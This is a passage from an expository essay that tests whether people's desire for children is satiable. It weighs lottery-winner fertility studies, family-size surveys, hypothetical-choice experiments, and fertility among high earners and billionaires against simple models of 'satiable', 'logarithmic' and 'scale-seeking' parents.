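To judge how small these responses are, we can compare them with what the three kinds of preference would imply for prizes of the same size, measured as a share of lifetime earnings. American winners earned an average of $27,490 a year before the win, or about $1.1 million over 40 years. For Sweden, 40 years of median disposable income comes to about 7.1 million kronor. The predictions come from the same small model, and the table leaves out the satiable parent, who never has extra children. For the American prizes, the shares and predictions use the median prize in each range.

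| Prize | Share of lifetime earnings | Scale-seeking prediction | Logarithmic prediction | Observed extra children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, men, 1 million kronor | 14% | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.056 (0.004 to 0.108) |
| Sweden, women, 1 million kronor | 14% | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.008 (−0.029 to 0.045) |
| US, $100,000 to $250,000 | 14% | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.014 (−0.011 to 0.038) |
| US, $250,000 to $500,000 | 33% | 2.2 | 0.65 | 0.003 (−0.044 to 0.051) |
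| US, $500,000 to $1 million | 57% | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.016 (−0.039 to 0.070) |
| US, over $1 million | 218% | 14.6 | 4.4 | 0.070 (−0.007 to 0.146) |

The observed figures cover ten years in Sweden and five in the United States, but the predictions cover a whole life. This leaves some doubt for smaller prizes. If only a third of the Swedish men were young enough, and had willing enough partners, to change their family size, the logarithmic prediction would fall from 0.28 to 0.09, inside the men's interval. The scale-seeking prediction would fall to 0.3, still well outside it.

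The largest American prizes are a stronger test because the median prize over $1 million was worth more than two lifetimes of earnings. Winners in their thirties may go on to earn more than they did before the win, but the median prize would still exceed their lifetime earnings even if those were twice as high as assumed here. A couple could not have fourteen children in five years, but they could have two, and both the scale-seeking and the logarithmic parent would want at least two more. These winners had 0.07 more children on average, or about one for every 14 winners.

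The top of that interval, an average of 0.146 extra children per winner, gives a rough limit on how common such preferences are. If everyone who wanted a much larger family and could have one had two extra children within five years, and nobody else changed their plans, that average would imply that about 7 percent of winners had the extra children. If only half of all winners could have more children, the share among those who could would be about 15 percent. The limit is loose because it is based on 815 winners in this range, but it still rules out both the scale-seeking and the logarithmic parent as a description of the typical winner.

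The Swedish results support the same conclusion when expressed as an elasticity. After ten years, winners had an average of 0.033 more children per million kronor, men and women combined. Without a large prize they would have had roughly 1.6 children by then, so a million kronor raised the number of children by about 2 percent and lifetime resources by 14 percent. The elasticity is therefore about 0.15, compared with 0 for the satiable parent, 1 for the logarithmic parent and more than 1 for the scale-seeking parent. Tsai and colleagues also estimate 0.15 for Taiwan, but the match may be a coincidence because the Swedish calculation counts all future earnings as part of a person's wealth.

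An elasticity of 0.15 is close to satiation. The most natural reading is that most people already have, or expect to have, about as many children as they want, and that a minority lack the money or the partner for a first child. This fits the finding that the effect was concentrated among childless people in Taiwan and among childless, unmarried winners in Sweden. But a desire for children that fades very quickly and never ends would produce much the same numbers.

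### What a prize at 35 cannot show

Age probably hides part of the response to lottery wins, but not a large part. The money may come too late for some winners, because by their mid-thirties most people have chosen a career, many have chosen a partner, and some have finished having children. If lateness were hiding a strong wish for more children, younger winners should respond much more than older ones. After five years, American winners aged 25 to 34 had 0.007 more children per $100,000 (interval −0.009 to 0.023), compared with 0.002 fewer for those aged 35 to 44. Bulman and colleagues also looked at winners aged 20 to 24 and did not find larger effects.

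Lottery winners seem to think of themselves as permanently richer, rather than treating the prize as a temporary break from ordinary life and leaving it out of their family plans. Swedish winners spent the money gradually, put most of their investments in safe assets, and were still more satisfied with their finances ten years later. They also worked somewhat less, and the reduction lasted. American winners' earnings stayed lower for years as well.

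Partners complicate the interpretation more. Having a child normally requires both partners to agree, and a winner who wants six children may be married to someone who is content with two. If couples have another child only when both want one, births after a win reflect the wishes of the less eager partner. Married Swedish winners kept about two thirds of the money under their own control, which may have given them more influence over the decision, but it could not remove a spouse's reluctance. Single winners are freer to look for someone who shares their wishes. In the United States they had hardly more extra children than married winners, but five years is a short time in which to find a partner and have a large family.

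A lottery makes one person rich and leaves everyone else as they were, which is the hardest limitation of this evidence to overcome. The winner's friends and most families at the local school still have two children. If people's wishes depend on what those around them do, we can't learn from a single winner how many children people would want in a society that had been rich for generations. Norms in such a society might shift towards larger families, which would make the lottery estimates too low. They could equally shift towards smaller ones, as they may have done in the countries that have grown rich so far.

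No one has yet given a large random group of 18-year-olds enough money to live on for life and then counted their children at 45. The 1832 lottery comes closest in length of follow-up, but its winners were already adults and its prizes were worth about five years' pay. The modern prizes that could support someone for life went to a few hundred people, and researchers followed their families for five or ten years.

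## How many children people say they want

When pollsters in rich countries ask people what number of children is best, most say two or three, and very few say more than four. These answers can reveal wishes that birth records cannot, because people may want more children than they have the money, partner or health to have. If even the number they wish for stops at two or three, the desire for descendants seems to be one that can be fully satisfied. The strength of this evidence depends on how the question is worded and what people assume when they answer.

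### Ideals, desires, intentions and births

Since 1936 Gallup, the American polling company, has asked people what they consider "the ideal number of children for a family to have". The question is about families in general, so a woman who wants no children herself can consistently answer "two".

Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover poorer countries, ask each woman how many children she would have if she could "choose exactly the number of children to have" in her whole life. They ask mothers to imagine going back to a time before they had any. The answer is the woman's own desired family size, although published tables often call it an ideal as well.

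An intention to have children is a plan, which can differ from a desire. The Generations and Gender Survey, a mainly European study, asks about intentions: "Do you intend to have a/another child during the next three years?" A woman who desires three children may intend to stop at one because her flat is small or her husband doesn't want more. To measure actual family size, the US Census Bureau asks women how many children they have given birth to.

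Desires matter most to an argument about preferences, but the longest series are about ideals.

### Answers in rich countries

Americans' ideal number of children averaged 2.7 in July 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*. Two was the most common answer, at 40 percent, while 27 percent said three, 11 percent four and 4 percent five or more. Only 4 percent chose one child and 2 percent none. Gallup's 2023 poll counted answers of six or more separately, and 2 percent of people gave one. Anyone with a scale-seeking preference would presumably be in that group.

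Americans' ideal family size was once larger, averaging 3.6 children in 1936, when 64 percent favoured at least three. That share had dropped to 28 percent by 1986 and has since risen to 42 percent.

The timing doesn't fit a gradual effect of wealth. Between 1936 and 1967 the United States became much richer, but the average ideal number of children stayed between 3.3 and 3.6. By 1973 it was 2.8. American incomes have more than doubled since then, yet the average has mostly moved between 2.4 and 2.7. Gallup attributes the sudden drop to changing norms and to alarm about overpopulation after the bestseller *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968. Even if that explanation is wrong, neither slow satiation nor a slow rise in the cost of children would produce a fall of half a child in six years.

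European women give even more uniform answers. Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014), in *Two Is Best?*, analysed 168 surveys conducted in 37 countries between 1979 and 2012. Six in ten women of reproductive age called two children ideal, with little difference between regions. In countries where women once favoured larger families, the ideal had moved towards two. The OECD finds that in most of its member countries, more than half of women aged 15 to 64 choose two and only about 8 percent on average choose one.

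### Answers in poorer countries

Women in poor countries have often wanted far more children. In the Demographic and Health Surveys of 1990 to 1994, ever-married women in 15 sub-Saharan countries wanted 5.8 on average, ranging from 3.9 in Kenya to 8.5 in Niger. In other regions the average was roughly 2.5 to 4.0 and had fallen appreciably in most countries over about 15 years.

A report by the demographer Charles Westoff on 60 countries between 2000 and 2008, summarised by New Security Beat, found that the number of children people wanted was still falling in most of the developing world. The exception was western and middle Africa, where women in some countries still wanted six. Westoff attributed falling birth rates in most of these countries mainly to a desire for smaller families, and much less to a reduction in unwanted births. PRB (2018), a demographic research organisation, compared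 the earliest and latest surveys in 11 countries and found that the desired number of children had fallen in all of them.

Newer international surveys cover more countries but are less representative. For *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026), UNFPA, the UN's population agency, surveyed 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Two children was the most common ideal in five of seven regional groups. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) reports that larger ideals were more common in the two sub-Saharan groups, and that men gave a higher ideal number on average than women. UNFPA warns that the results are not nationally representative. Internet users in poor countries are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours, so the survey may understate how many children people there want.

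Wanted family size therefore falls as countries move out of poverty, and then seems to stop falling. Americans are richer than most Europeans and name slightly more children. Within the United States, however, Gallup found in 2018 that people with higher incomes and college degrees named fewer children as ideal. Neither comparison isolates the effect of money. Richer people also have more schooling and lose more income when they take time off work to raise children. In Niger in 1990, a woman could expect some of her children to die, so she may have wanted as many as 8.5 partly to allow for those deaths.

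### People who have fewer children than they want

Many people have fewer children than they want. For UNFPA's *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries, including South Korea and Nigeria. Two was the most common desired number of children in every country. Among respondents aged 50 and over, 31 percent had had fewer children than they would ideally have chosen, 12 percent had had more and 38 percent had had their ideal number. The others did not know or did not answer.

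The shortfall is common but probably small for most people. If everyone who missed their ideal missed it by one child, giving everyone their ideal number would add about 0.2 children per person. If those who fell short had wanted two more each, it would add about 0.5. Increases of that size matter a great deal to a government with a shrinking population, but they are tiny compared with what a scale-seeking parent would want.

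In UNFPA's survey, 39 percent of parents and people who wanted children said that financial limitations had led or would lead them to have fewer children than they had initially wanted. This was the most common reason, followed by unemployment or insecure work at 21 percent, housing at 19 percent and the lack of a suitable partner at 14 percent.

These figures may overstate how often money keeps people from having the children they want, because respondents were asked what factors "have led or are likely to lead you to have fewer children", which assumes that they have or will have fewer than they want. More people named money than reported such a shortfall, even among those over 50. Among adults of reproductive age, only 11 percent expected to have fewer children than they wanted, although 45 percent did not know or would not say.

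The share naming financial limitations also has little to do with how rich a country is. It was 58 percent in South Korea, 38 percent in the United States, 32 percent in Nigeria and 19 percent in Sweden. South Koreans are many times richer than Nigerians, so they can hardly be short of money in the same sense. They are more likely thinking of what a proper upbringing costs in South Korea, including housing and childcare. They also named those two concerns more often than people in most of the other countries. This fits the economists' account, in which the price of a child rises with parents' wages and standards.

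Some people take such gaps between desired and actual family size as proof that fertility decline does not reflect preferences. Gallup suggests that practical difficulties may explain falling births better than changing attitudes do. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Americans Have Not Been Able to Have the Number of Children* that American fertility could rise above replacement if people had the number of children they consider ideal for themselves. Population Connection, which campaigns for slower population growth, objects in *The “real fertility crisis”?* that UNFPA's language equates missing a preferred family size with forced childbearing.

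People can have fewer children than they want and still have satiable preferences. A woman who has one child and wants two would be satisfied by a second. Her case shows why we shouldn't infer preferences directly from birth rates, but it isn't evidence that she would want a third. To learn whether people want large families, we have to look at how many children they say they want. In UNFPA's 2025 survey, only 10 percent of men and 11 percent of women wanted four or more, according to Population Connection.

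The gap between ideals and births also predates the recent decline. American wives born around 1908 averaged 2.3 children, when Gallup's respondents considered 3.6 ideal. Women born between 1973 and 1977 averaged 2.2, while the ideal during their childbearing years was around 2.5. The gap looks larger today partly because Gallup compares an average ideal of 2.7 with a total fertility rate of 1.6, which postponed births may be lowering.

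### Why the answers may mislead

Frank Newport, a senior scientist at Gallup, seems to doubt that its question measures what people want for themselves. Population Connection's *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility* quotes him describing the answers as perceptions of "an idealized state of affairs". When YouGov asked people about their own wishes, 7 to 8 percent wanted no children and about 10 percent wanted one. In Gallup's poll, the figures were 2 and 4 percent. The polls covered different countries, so the comparison is loose, but people seem more willing to choose a small family for themselves than to recommend one.

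The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a dispute over the same question in *What do you think is the ideal number of children* (2025). The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, uses Gallup's wording. The sociologist Philip Cohen criticised the demographer Lyman Stone for treating the answers as the number of children women want, and Gelman agrees with the criticism. Stone replied that he relies mainly on his own surveys, which ask women what they personally want.

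Cohen also attributed a recent jump in the answer "as many as you want" to the survey's move online. Interviewers used to record the answer only when someone volunteered it, but the web version lists it as an option, and 88 percent of respondents answered online in 2021. The answer more naturally means that each family should decide for itself than that the respondent wants unlimited children.

People may also base their ideal on the families they know. In Gelman's example, equal numbers of families have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children. The average family has two children, but the average child lives in a family with three, because more of the children live in large families and none live with childless couples. People whose ideal is the family size they grew up with would therefore name more children than the average couple has. In 1936 many Americans had grown up with several siblings, which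 may help explain an ideal of 3.6 during the Depression.

When asked how many children they want, parents tend to name at least as many as they already have, perhaps because it feels wrong to call a living child one too many. In Cameroon in 1991, women without children wanted 6.6 on average, while those with six or more wanted 8.3. The DHS Program found that men's ideals also rose with the number of surviving children. Some of this difference reflects real preferences, since people who want many children go on to have them. An average above eight still shows that people can want very large families, and that human nature alone does not explain why such answers are nearly absent in rich countries.

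People can also adjust their stated wishes downwards. A mother of two who once wanted four may come to believe she always wanted two. Surveys would miss some unmet wishes as a result, though evidently not all, since almost a third of the over-50s in UNFPA's survey said they had had fewer children than they wanted. Hard times can also change how many children people want. N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe* reports that ideal family size fell in Greece during the recession, while actual family size stayed the same, and that ideals hardly changed in Italy.

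The Greek answers point to the most serious problem for the argument from satiation, which is that people may assume present costs when they name a number. A scale-seeking parent thinking of her own salary and flat might truthfully answer "two" because two is the best she can do. If she ignored all costs, she could not name a best number, since she would always prefer another child. An answer of "two" is therefore strong evidence of satiation only if people would still give it when children cost them nothing.

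### Supposing that money were no obstacle

A direct test would be to ask people how many children they would want if neither money nor time limited them. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, women can imagine a free choice but are not told to imagine being rich. Several experiments come closer by varying people's hypothetical finances.

In *Economic resources and parity among US women*, Behrman, Marshall and Percheski (2026) showed 1,794 American women aged 18 to 35 pairs of imaginary families and asked which they would prefer. The families varied at random in several respects, including the number of children and whether the household struggled to pay its monthly bills or had plenty left over. The researchers found no evidence that larger families became more appealing when there was plenty left over, as they should have if money were what held women back. They also found no evidence that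 smaller families became more appealing when money was tight.

Because the number of children was one of several features, the women had little reason to guess what the researchers were testing. Earlier experiments, which Behrman and colleagues review, asked about children openly and mostly found the opposite. Norwegian and Italian respondents who read optimistic accounts of the economic future intended to have more children. People in Germany and the United States wanted larger families when researchers told them to imagine higher hourly wages. This last result also counts against the price-of-time theory, unless people forget about lost earnings when they answer a hypothetical question.

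In all of these experiments, children still take time and money. A family with plenty of money left after its bills still has to find time for a baby, and is still far from having ten times its present wealth. The new experiment counts against the idea that ordinary money worries suppress a strong wish for more children in young American women. It can't show what they would want if childcare were free and they never had to work.

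A related experiment suggests that even the wish for two children is weak. Behrman, Marshall and Keusch, in *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, report that when women also had to weigh work, money and relationships, they did not clearly prefer two children to none, one or three, but did clearly prefer two to four. Being married and being able to pay the bills mattered more to them than having two children. A scale-seeking desire is a poor match for preferences that barely change between none and three children and then fall at four, though the fall could again come from the work that four children involve.

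### The argument from changed priorities

A weak preference for two children would help explain how births can fall while the stated ideal stays the same. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine argue more broadly that parenthood has lost importance relative to other things adults want from life, and that recent changes in income and prices cannot explain the decline. They call this loss of importance "shifting priorities".

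NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* (2025) reports that, in the countries it covers, each recent cohort of women has had fewer children by a given age than the one before, and the share still childless at 30 has risen to nearly half or more in the youngest cohorts. A recession or a rise in childcare fees might explain a few years of low births, but would not easily explain a decline that continues from cohort to cohort. Studies of individuals find that extra income raises births, which makes the decline in growing economies harder to explain.

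Financial incentives also have little effect on births. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, cite a review of two dozen articles which suggests that payments worth 10 percent of a household's budget raise births by 0.5 to 4.1 percent. At the top of that range, $8,500 per household would raise the American total fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69. Because the payments are tied to having a baby, they make children cheaper as well as making parents richer, so the effect of wealth alone is presumably smaller. Extensions of paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria had no effect on completed fertility.

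The direct evidence for changed priorities is thinner. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 71 percent of Americans said that an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 61 percent said the same of close friends and only 26 percent of having children. But a single poll cannot show a change over time. Kearney and Levine also point to more intensive parenting, declining religion and the influence of other people. One study they cite found that workers had fewer children when their co-workers did, and others found that Brazilian soap operas featuring small families lowered births.

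In *New Paper Explores the Complex Factors Behind Declining Fertility*, Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank, accepts their reading of the evidence but finds the conclusion vague. He has a point, since "shifting priorities" comes close to restating that people now choose other things over children. He also gives more weight to housing, noting in the Institute for Family Studies' version of his comment that cheaper mortgages seem to raise fertility and that young people may see owning a home as something they need before starting a family.

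Kearney and Levine themselves cite a Brazilian housing-credit lottery that supports an economic explanation. People who won access in their twenties ended up with more children than people who won it in their thirties. This suggests that money matters more when it arrives before people have settled their life plans. Kearney and Levine allow that large, lasting changes in income and prices might affect how young people plan, and their evidence against economic causes comes mostly from smaller or later changes.

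It is also hard to tell whether people's priorities have changed or whether having a child now means giving up more. Kearney and Levine observe that parents give up more by having a child when travel, entertainment and careers become more rewarding, which extends the economists' idea of opportunity cost. People could therefore have fewer children than their grandparents did even if they like children just as much.

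The small model of three parents illustrates why this is weak evidence about satiation. If everything except children becomes 20 percent more satisfying, the scale-seeking parent has about 1.1 children instead of 2, but would still spend a whole windfall on having more, which actual lottery winners did not do.

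## Family size among the richest people and countries

Survey respondents may have to imagine having plenty of money, but rich people already have it. If parents stop at two children because a third would cost too much, people with high incomes should have many more, and billionaires should have as many as they want. In Sweden and the United States, the rich tend to have only slightly larger families than other people. The average American billionaire has about three children.

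### Lifetime income and family size in Sweden

Income in a single year is a poor guide to how rich someone will be. A trainee doctor may earn less than a bus driver of the same age, and a mother's pay usually drops after a birth. In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, Kolk (2022) therefore added up people's incomes over their working lives. He used registers covering everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970 who had neither died nor emigrated, and followed them from age 20 to 60, or until 2012 if they were still under 60 then.

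Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every generation. Those in the lowest income groups had fewer than 1.5 on average, while those in the higher groups had well over 2. At very high incomes, the average was about 3.5 for men born in 1940 and about 2.5 for later generations, although few men earned that much.

Among women born in 1940, those with higher incomes had fewer children, but the pattern had reversed for women born in 1960. In the later group, the average number of children rose with total disposable income by age 50 up to 5 to 6 million kronor, a little above the median. It declined modestly at higher incomes but stayed above the average for all women. The reversal is weaker when income is measured by earnings alone, because disposable income also includes parental-leave pay and child allowances, most of which go to mothers.

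Most of the difference in family size between rich and poor comes from poorer people who have few children or none. Large families account for almost none of it, since fewer than 7 percent of Swedes in the study had four or more children, and fewer than 1.5 percent had five or more. Kolk points out in *Income and fertility* that incomes were highest among people with two to four children and somewhat lower among those with five or more. He suggests that a growing number of poorer Swedes never find a partner to have children with.

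Income and marriage are also linked in Japan, where few people have children outside marriage. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich*, 85 percent of men aged 25 to 34 in Tokyo's lowest income category were unmarried in 2003, compared with 35 percent in the highest.

None of this proves that higher incomes lead to more children. Women may prefer men with better prospects, and fathers may work longer hours because they have a family to support. The lottery results of Cesarini and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect of money, with an elasticity of number of children to lifetime resources of about 0.15. If that held at all income levels, someone with four times the lifetime resources would have about 23 percent more children, say 2.2 instead of 1.8. Money alone could therefore explain part of the Swedish pattern even if hardly anyone wanted a large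 family.

Swedish incomes also rose between generations, but completed fertility was stable across all the generations that Kolk studied. The most common disposable income by age 50, adjusted for inflation, was 3.9 million kronor for women born in 1950 and 4.6 million for women born in 1960. The link between higher income and having more children therefore appeared only in comparisons between people of the same generation.

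One possible reason is that a high income helps people get things in limited supply, such as a partner or a house near a good school. Another is that when wages rise, everyone gives up more income for each hour spent away from work. Kolk warns that his findings concern people's relative position within a society and are probably not relevant to how fertility changes as societies grow richer over long periods. The argument from fertility to preferences concerns such long-run growth, so the Swedish gradient does little to weaken it.

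### Educated American women and hired childcare

Among American wives born up to 1960, Jones and colleagues found no sign that those who could easily afford a nanny had more children. That pattern may have appeared since then, at least when researchers compare women by education instead of income.

*Highly Educated Women No Longer Have Fewer Kids* (Hazan and Zoabi, 2016) reports that in 1980 American women had fewer children the more education they had. By 2001 to 2011, the relationship was U-shaped. The fertility rate of women with advanced degrees had risen by 0.7 children, or more than half. These women also worked longer hours than less educated women, so they had not simply given up their careers to have children.

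Hazan and Zoabi argue that fertility rose among highly educated women because childcare became cheaper relative to their earnings. Graduates' pay had grown faster than the pay of the women who typically provide childcare. To test this explanation, they divided the average wage of childcare workers in each state and year by each woman's own wage, and found that women with a lower ratio were more likely to give birth that year. The change in the ratio accounted for about a third of the rise in fertility among highly educated women. Between 1990 and 2008, these women also sharply increased the hours of childcare they paid for, while women without a degree did not.

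The increase did not seem to come from husbands taking over the childcare, since the husbands of highly educated women worked longer hours than other husbands, even with a newborn at home. Marriage could not explain it either, because women with advanced degrees were slightly less likely to be married than women with only a college degree. Fertility treatment accounted for less than 1 percent of births, and the pattern was the same in states that require insurers to cover it.

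That leaves about two thirds of the increase unexplained. Cheaper childcare accounts for only about a quarter of a child per woman.

The fertility level reached matters more than the size of the increase. Because the rise of 0.7 children per woman was more than half the starting level, fertility must have started below 1.4 and ended below 2.1. When childcare became more affordable, highly educated women moved up towards the two children that most people call ideal, but on average did not exceed that number. Hazan and Zoabi similarly say that the change let women pursue demanding careers and still have the family size they wanted.

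### How many children billionaires have

Money hardly limits how many children a billionaire can have. Wilken (2025), in *Marrying a Billionaire*, used the Forbes rich lists for 2010 to 2022, Wikipedia articles and other material to assemble data on 948 American billionaires and their spouses. They had 2.99 children on average, according to a Taipei Times column by Lionel Laurent (2025). Laurent also found an average of just over three among the 100 richest Americans on another list.

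It is hard to say how many children the richest people would have had without their money. The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft, in *How to Marry a Billionaire*, compares them with American women, who have about 1.3 children on average. But that average is so low that it must include many women who have not finished having children. American women born in 1960 had an average of 2.0, so a fairer estimate of the difference between the two groups is about one child.

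Even that one extra child may not be due to wealth. Hopcroft notes that 88 percent of the billionaires are men, who can go on having children with a younger wife, and that 74 percent are married, compared with 48 percent of the general population. Many are also old enough to have started their families when Americans had more children. On the other hand, Forbes and Wikipedia may undercount billionaires' children, since they can list only those the public knows about.

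Inheritance figures provide a second estimate. According to Wealth Professional's *Billionaire cohort and wealth at new highs, but what’s in their portfolios?*, 686 North American billionaires are expected to leave estates to about 2,120 spouses and adult children, an average of 3.1 heirs each. The average number of adult children would therefore be between 2.1, if every billionaire left a spouse, and 3.1, if none did.

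### How many they could afford

Laurent cites an estimate of $310,605 for raising an American child to adulthood. At that price, $1 billion would pay for raising about 3,220 children. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Richest 15 U.S. Centi-Billionaires See Wealth Surge 33 Percent to $3.2 Trillion* (2026) counts 935 American billionaires with $8.1 trillion between them, or an average of $8.66 billion each. Rich parents spend more on each child than other parents, so the table includes two higher costs per child.

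| Cost per child | Children a $1 billion fortune would pay for | Children an $8.66 billion fortune would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $310,605, the ordinary American cost | 3,220 | 27,900 |
| $3.1 million, ten times as much | 322 | 2,790 |
| $100 million, including an inheritance | 10 | 87 |

With $1 billion and the ordinary cost per child, the logarithmic parent from the small model would spend $300 million on 966 children. The scale-seeking parent would have about 3,215 children and keep $1.4 million to live on.

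No couple could have 966 children by themselves, so biology explains part of the gap between these numbers and three. But surrogacy removes that limit for anyone rich enough. If an egg donor and a surrogate added $200,000 to the cost of each child, $1 billion would still pay for about 1,960 children.

Timing may explain some of the gap. Many people who build a company become billionaires only in middle age, when their families are complete, whereas heirs can expect to be rich from childhood. By Hopcroft's figures, about 21 percent of the male billionaires and 68 percent of the female ones inherited their money, or roughly a quarter of the whole group. If all the others had only two children each, the heirs would have to average 5.7 for the overall average to reach 2.99. The heirs' actual average is probably much lower, since nothing suggests that the founders had unusually small families.

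Billionaires seem to respond even less to wealth than lottery winners do. The American winners earned about $1.1 million over a working life, so a billionaire has at least 900 times as much. If an elasticity of 0.15 still held at that level, someone who would otherwise have two children would have between five and six. Having three instead of two implies an elasticity of about 0.06. This is consistent with a desire for children that fades quickly, although billionaires are not a random sample, so the figure does not estimate the effect of wealth itself.

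A defender of scale-seeking preferences could reply that billionaires have few children because they want to leave each one a very large fortune. If the $3.3 trillion in those North American estates were split equally among the 2,120 spouses and children, each would receive about $1.6 billion, and on this view billionaires would hate to leave any child much less.

But parents choose that standard themselves. A scale-seeking parent would rather leave $500 million to each of ten children than $1.6 billion to each of three. In Becker and Barro's model, too, extra inherited wealth increases the number of heirs but not the wealth of each. Billionaires mostly leave more to each child instead of having more children.

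Laurent describes a theory that would explain this. Billionaires may resemble medieval dynasties, whose priorities were succession and keeping the family's capital together. Wilken also stresses dynasty-making, and in her data, 95 percent of billionaires' spouses are upper class. In Wealth Professional's figures, 23 percent of adult heirs already work in the main family business. All five children of Bernard Arnault, who controls the luxury group LVMH, have roles in the company. A dynasty needs enough heirs to make succession safe, and perhaps a few more to choose from, but a hundred heirs would break up the family fortune.

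Laurent prefers a simpler explanation, that more money lets people have the number of children they want. If he is right, very rich people want about three children, which is close to the average ideal of 2.7 among Americans in general.

### Musk, Durov and sperm donation

A few very rich men have unusually many children. Elon Musk has at least 14, according to Fortune (2025). Laurent reports that Pavel Durov, who owns the messaging service Telegram, has six and claims to have fathered another 100 through sperm donations in 12 countries.

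Wilken's data cannot include many such men. With an average of 2.99 children, at most 5.5 percent of the billionaires could have 20 if all the rest had two. The true share must be much smaller, because many billionaires have three or four. The average omits any children whose fathers have kept them secret, but secrecy would have to be very common to change this conclusion.

Musk's stated reasons are more about humanity than about his own family line. He has said that the fear of extinction keeps him awake at night and that "Low birth rates will end civilization". Other people's children would relieve that fear just as well as his own, so his statements are evidence that he wants more people to exist. He may also have had other motives for having children himself.

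Even Musk, who has 14 children by several mothers, has had only a tiny fraction of the children he could afford. The 15 richest Americans, including Musk, have an average of $213 billion each, enough to pay for nearly 690,000 ordinary upbringings. His time and the willingness of the other people involved also limit how many children he can have.

Durov's 100 donor-conceived children are more informative, because donating sperm takes a man only a few hours, and other people bear, raise and pay for the child. A man who wanted as many biological descendants as possible could hardly find an easier way to have them, and he wouldn't need to be rich.

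Yet American sperm banks pay their donors. If many men placed a high value on having descendants they would never meet, they would donate for nothing, and some would pay to donate. Not every man could father as many children as Durov, since clinics need only as much sperm as their patients use and many countries limit the number of families per donor. But clinics wouldn't have to pay if they had plenty of unpaid volunteers.

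Some men may want the descendants but be put off sperm donation by the medical screening, a partner's objections, or the thought of a stranger turning up twenty years later. These are real drawbacks, but they are small compared with the demands of raising even one child, and they would not deter a man with a scale-seeking preference for descendants.

A better explanation is that most men who want children want to raise them and be part of their lives, which sperm donation does not offer. Its rarity is strong evidence against a widespread desire for biological descendants as such, but it doesn't show whether people would like to raise more children if they had the time. The rarity of egg donation supports the same conclusions less clearly, because egg donation is more invasive and a woman can donate only a limited number of times.

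### Wealth and children before the transition

For most of history, richer people had more children who survived. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton found this among men in pre-industrial England, and the anthropologist Laura Betzig has described how powerful rulers kept many wives. In his review of earlier research, Kolk considers the link between resources and childbearing in historical societies well established. Births also responded to wages and grain prices, as Malthus would have expected.

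These people may not have been the scale-seekers that are missing from modern rich countries, even though they turned their greater resources into more descendants. Kolk notes that the rich had a stronger advantage in surviving children than in births within marriage. A prosperous farmer could marry while a labourer was still saving, and the farmer's children were less likely to die in a bad winter. He would have left more descendants even if both men wanted the same number, or had never thought about a number.

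Contraception was also unreliable, so anyone who wanted sex and a marriage usually got children as well. A ruler with fifty wives might have wanted sex, alliances with the wives' families or a visible sign of his rank. He would also have wanted an heir, but one wife, or a few in case of infertility and early deaths, would usually have been enough. We can't tell from the number of his children which of these he wanted.

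The fall in birth rates as people gained more control over births helps to separate these motives. Across Europe, high-status groups led this fall in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and for most of the twentieth century richer people in most rich countries had fewer children than poorer ones. If the rich had wanted as many descendants as they could support, they should have been the last to limit their families.

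This evidence is not conclusive, because the cost of children was changing at the same time. Upper-class families were expected to provide more schooling, and where the law required estates to be divided, each extra child left the others with less land. Marriage customs also changed, so a man who would once have had several wives could legally have only one. Still, modern billionaires can afford these costs, can divorce and remarry, and can control whether they conceive. They have kept some of the old elite's habits, including marrying within their own class, but they do not have families as large as the largest of the old elite's.

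The historical record is therefore better evidence of how wealth used to affect family size than of how many children wealthy people wanted. Why people might have evolved to want sex and status more reliably than descendants is a separate question.

### Whether fertility rises again in the richest countries

In 2009, Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari published *Advances in development reverse fertility declines* in *Nature*. They measured development with the Human Development Index, which combines a country's income, education and life expectancy. Fertility falls as countries rise on this index, but the paper reported that it begins to rise again at very high levels of development. If so, low fertility might be a temporary stage, and people might want larger families once their societies are rich enough.

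Kolk cites a 2019 paper by Jonathan Fox, Sebastian Klüsener and Myrskylä that found evidence of the same pattern among regions within European countries. In *Income and fertility*, Kolk goes further and speculates that during this century the world's richest countries will come to have higher fertility than less wealthy ones.

Bloom and colleagues report that the relationship between average income and fertility has turned positive in some countries and at high income levels. They cite four reasons: parental leave and public childcare, fathers who do more of the parenting, wider acceptance of working mothers, and jobs that make it easier to switch between part-time and full-time hours. All four make it easier to combine children with a career, so they could explain the change even if people in richer countries don't want more children than people elsewhere.

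The timing of births could also make fertility seem to recover, because the total fertility rate rises when women stop postponing births. If that happened first in the most developed countries, their rates would have risen first, without any change in completed family size. Geruso and Spears note that government measures to encourage births can also move the annual figures a lot while hardly changing how many children women have over their lifetimes.

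This pattern has largely disappeared in more recent data. In a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where both work, they found that more developed countries now clearly tend to have lower fertility. Marois says the result surprised many demographers. Fertility has fallen steeply even in the Nordic countries, once seen as models for combining work and family.

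The 2019 fertility rates that Bloom and colleagues list for the OECD countries show part of the change. Within western Europe, Sweden and Denmark were at about 1.7 while Italy, Spain and Greece were at about 1.2 to 1.3, which helps explain why a rebound looked plausible. But Finland had already dropped to 1.36, and Luxembourg and Switzerland, which are richer than any of these countries, were at 1.35 and 1.49. Mexico and Turkey, which are much poorer, were both above 1.9.

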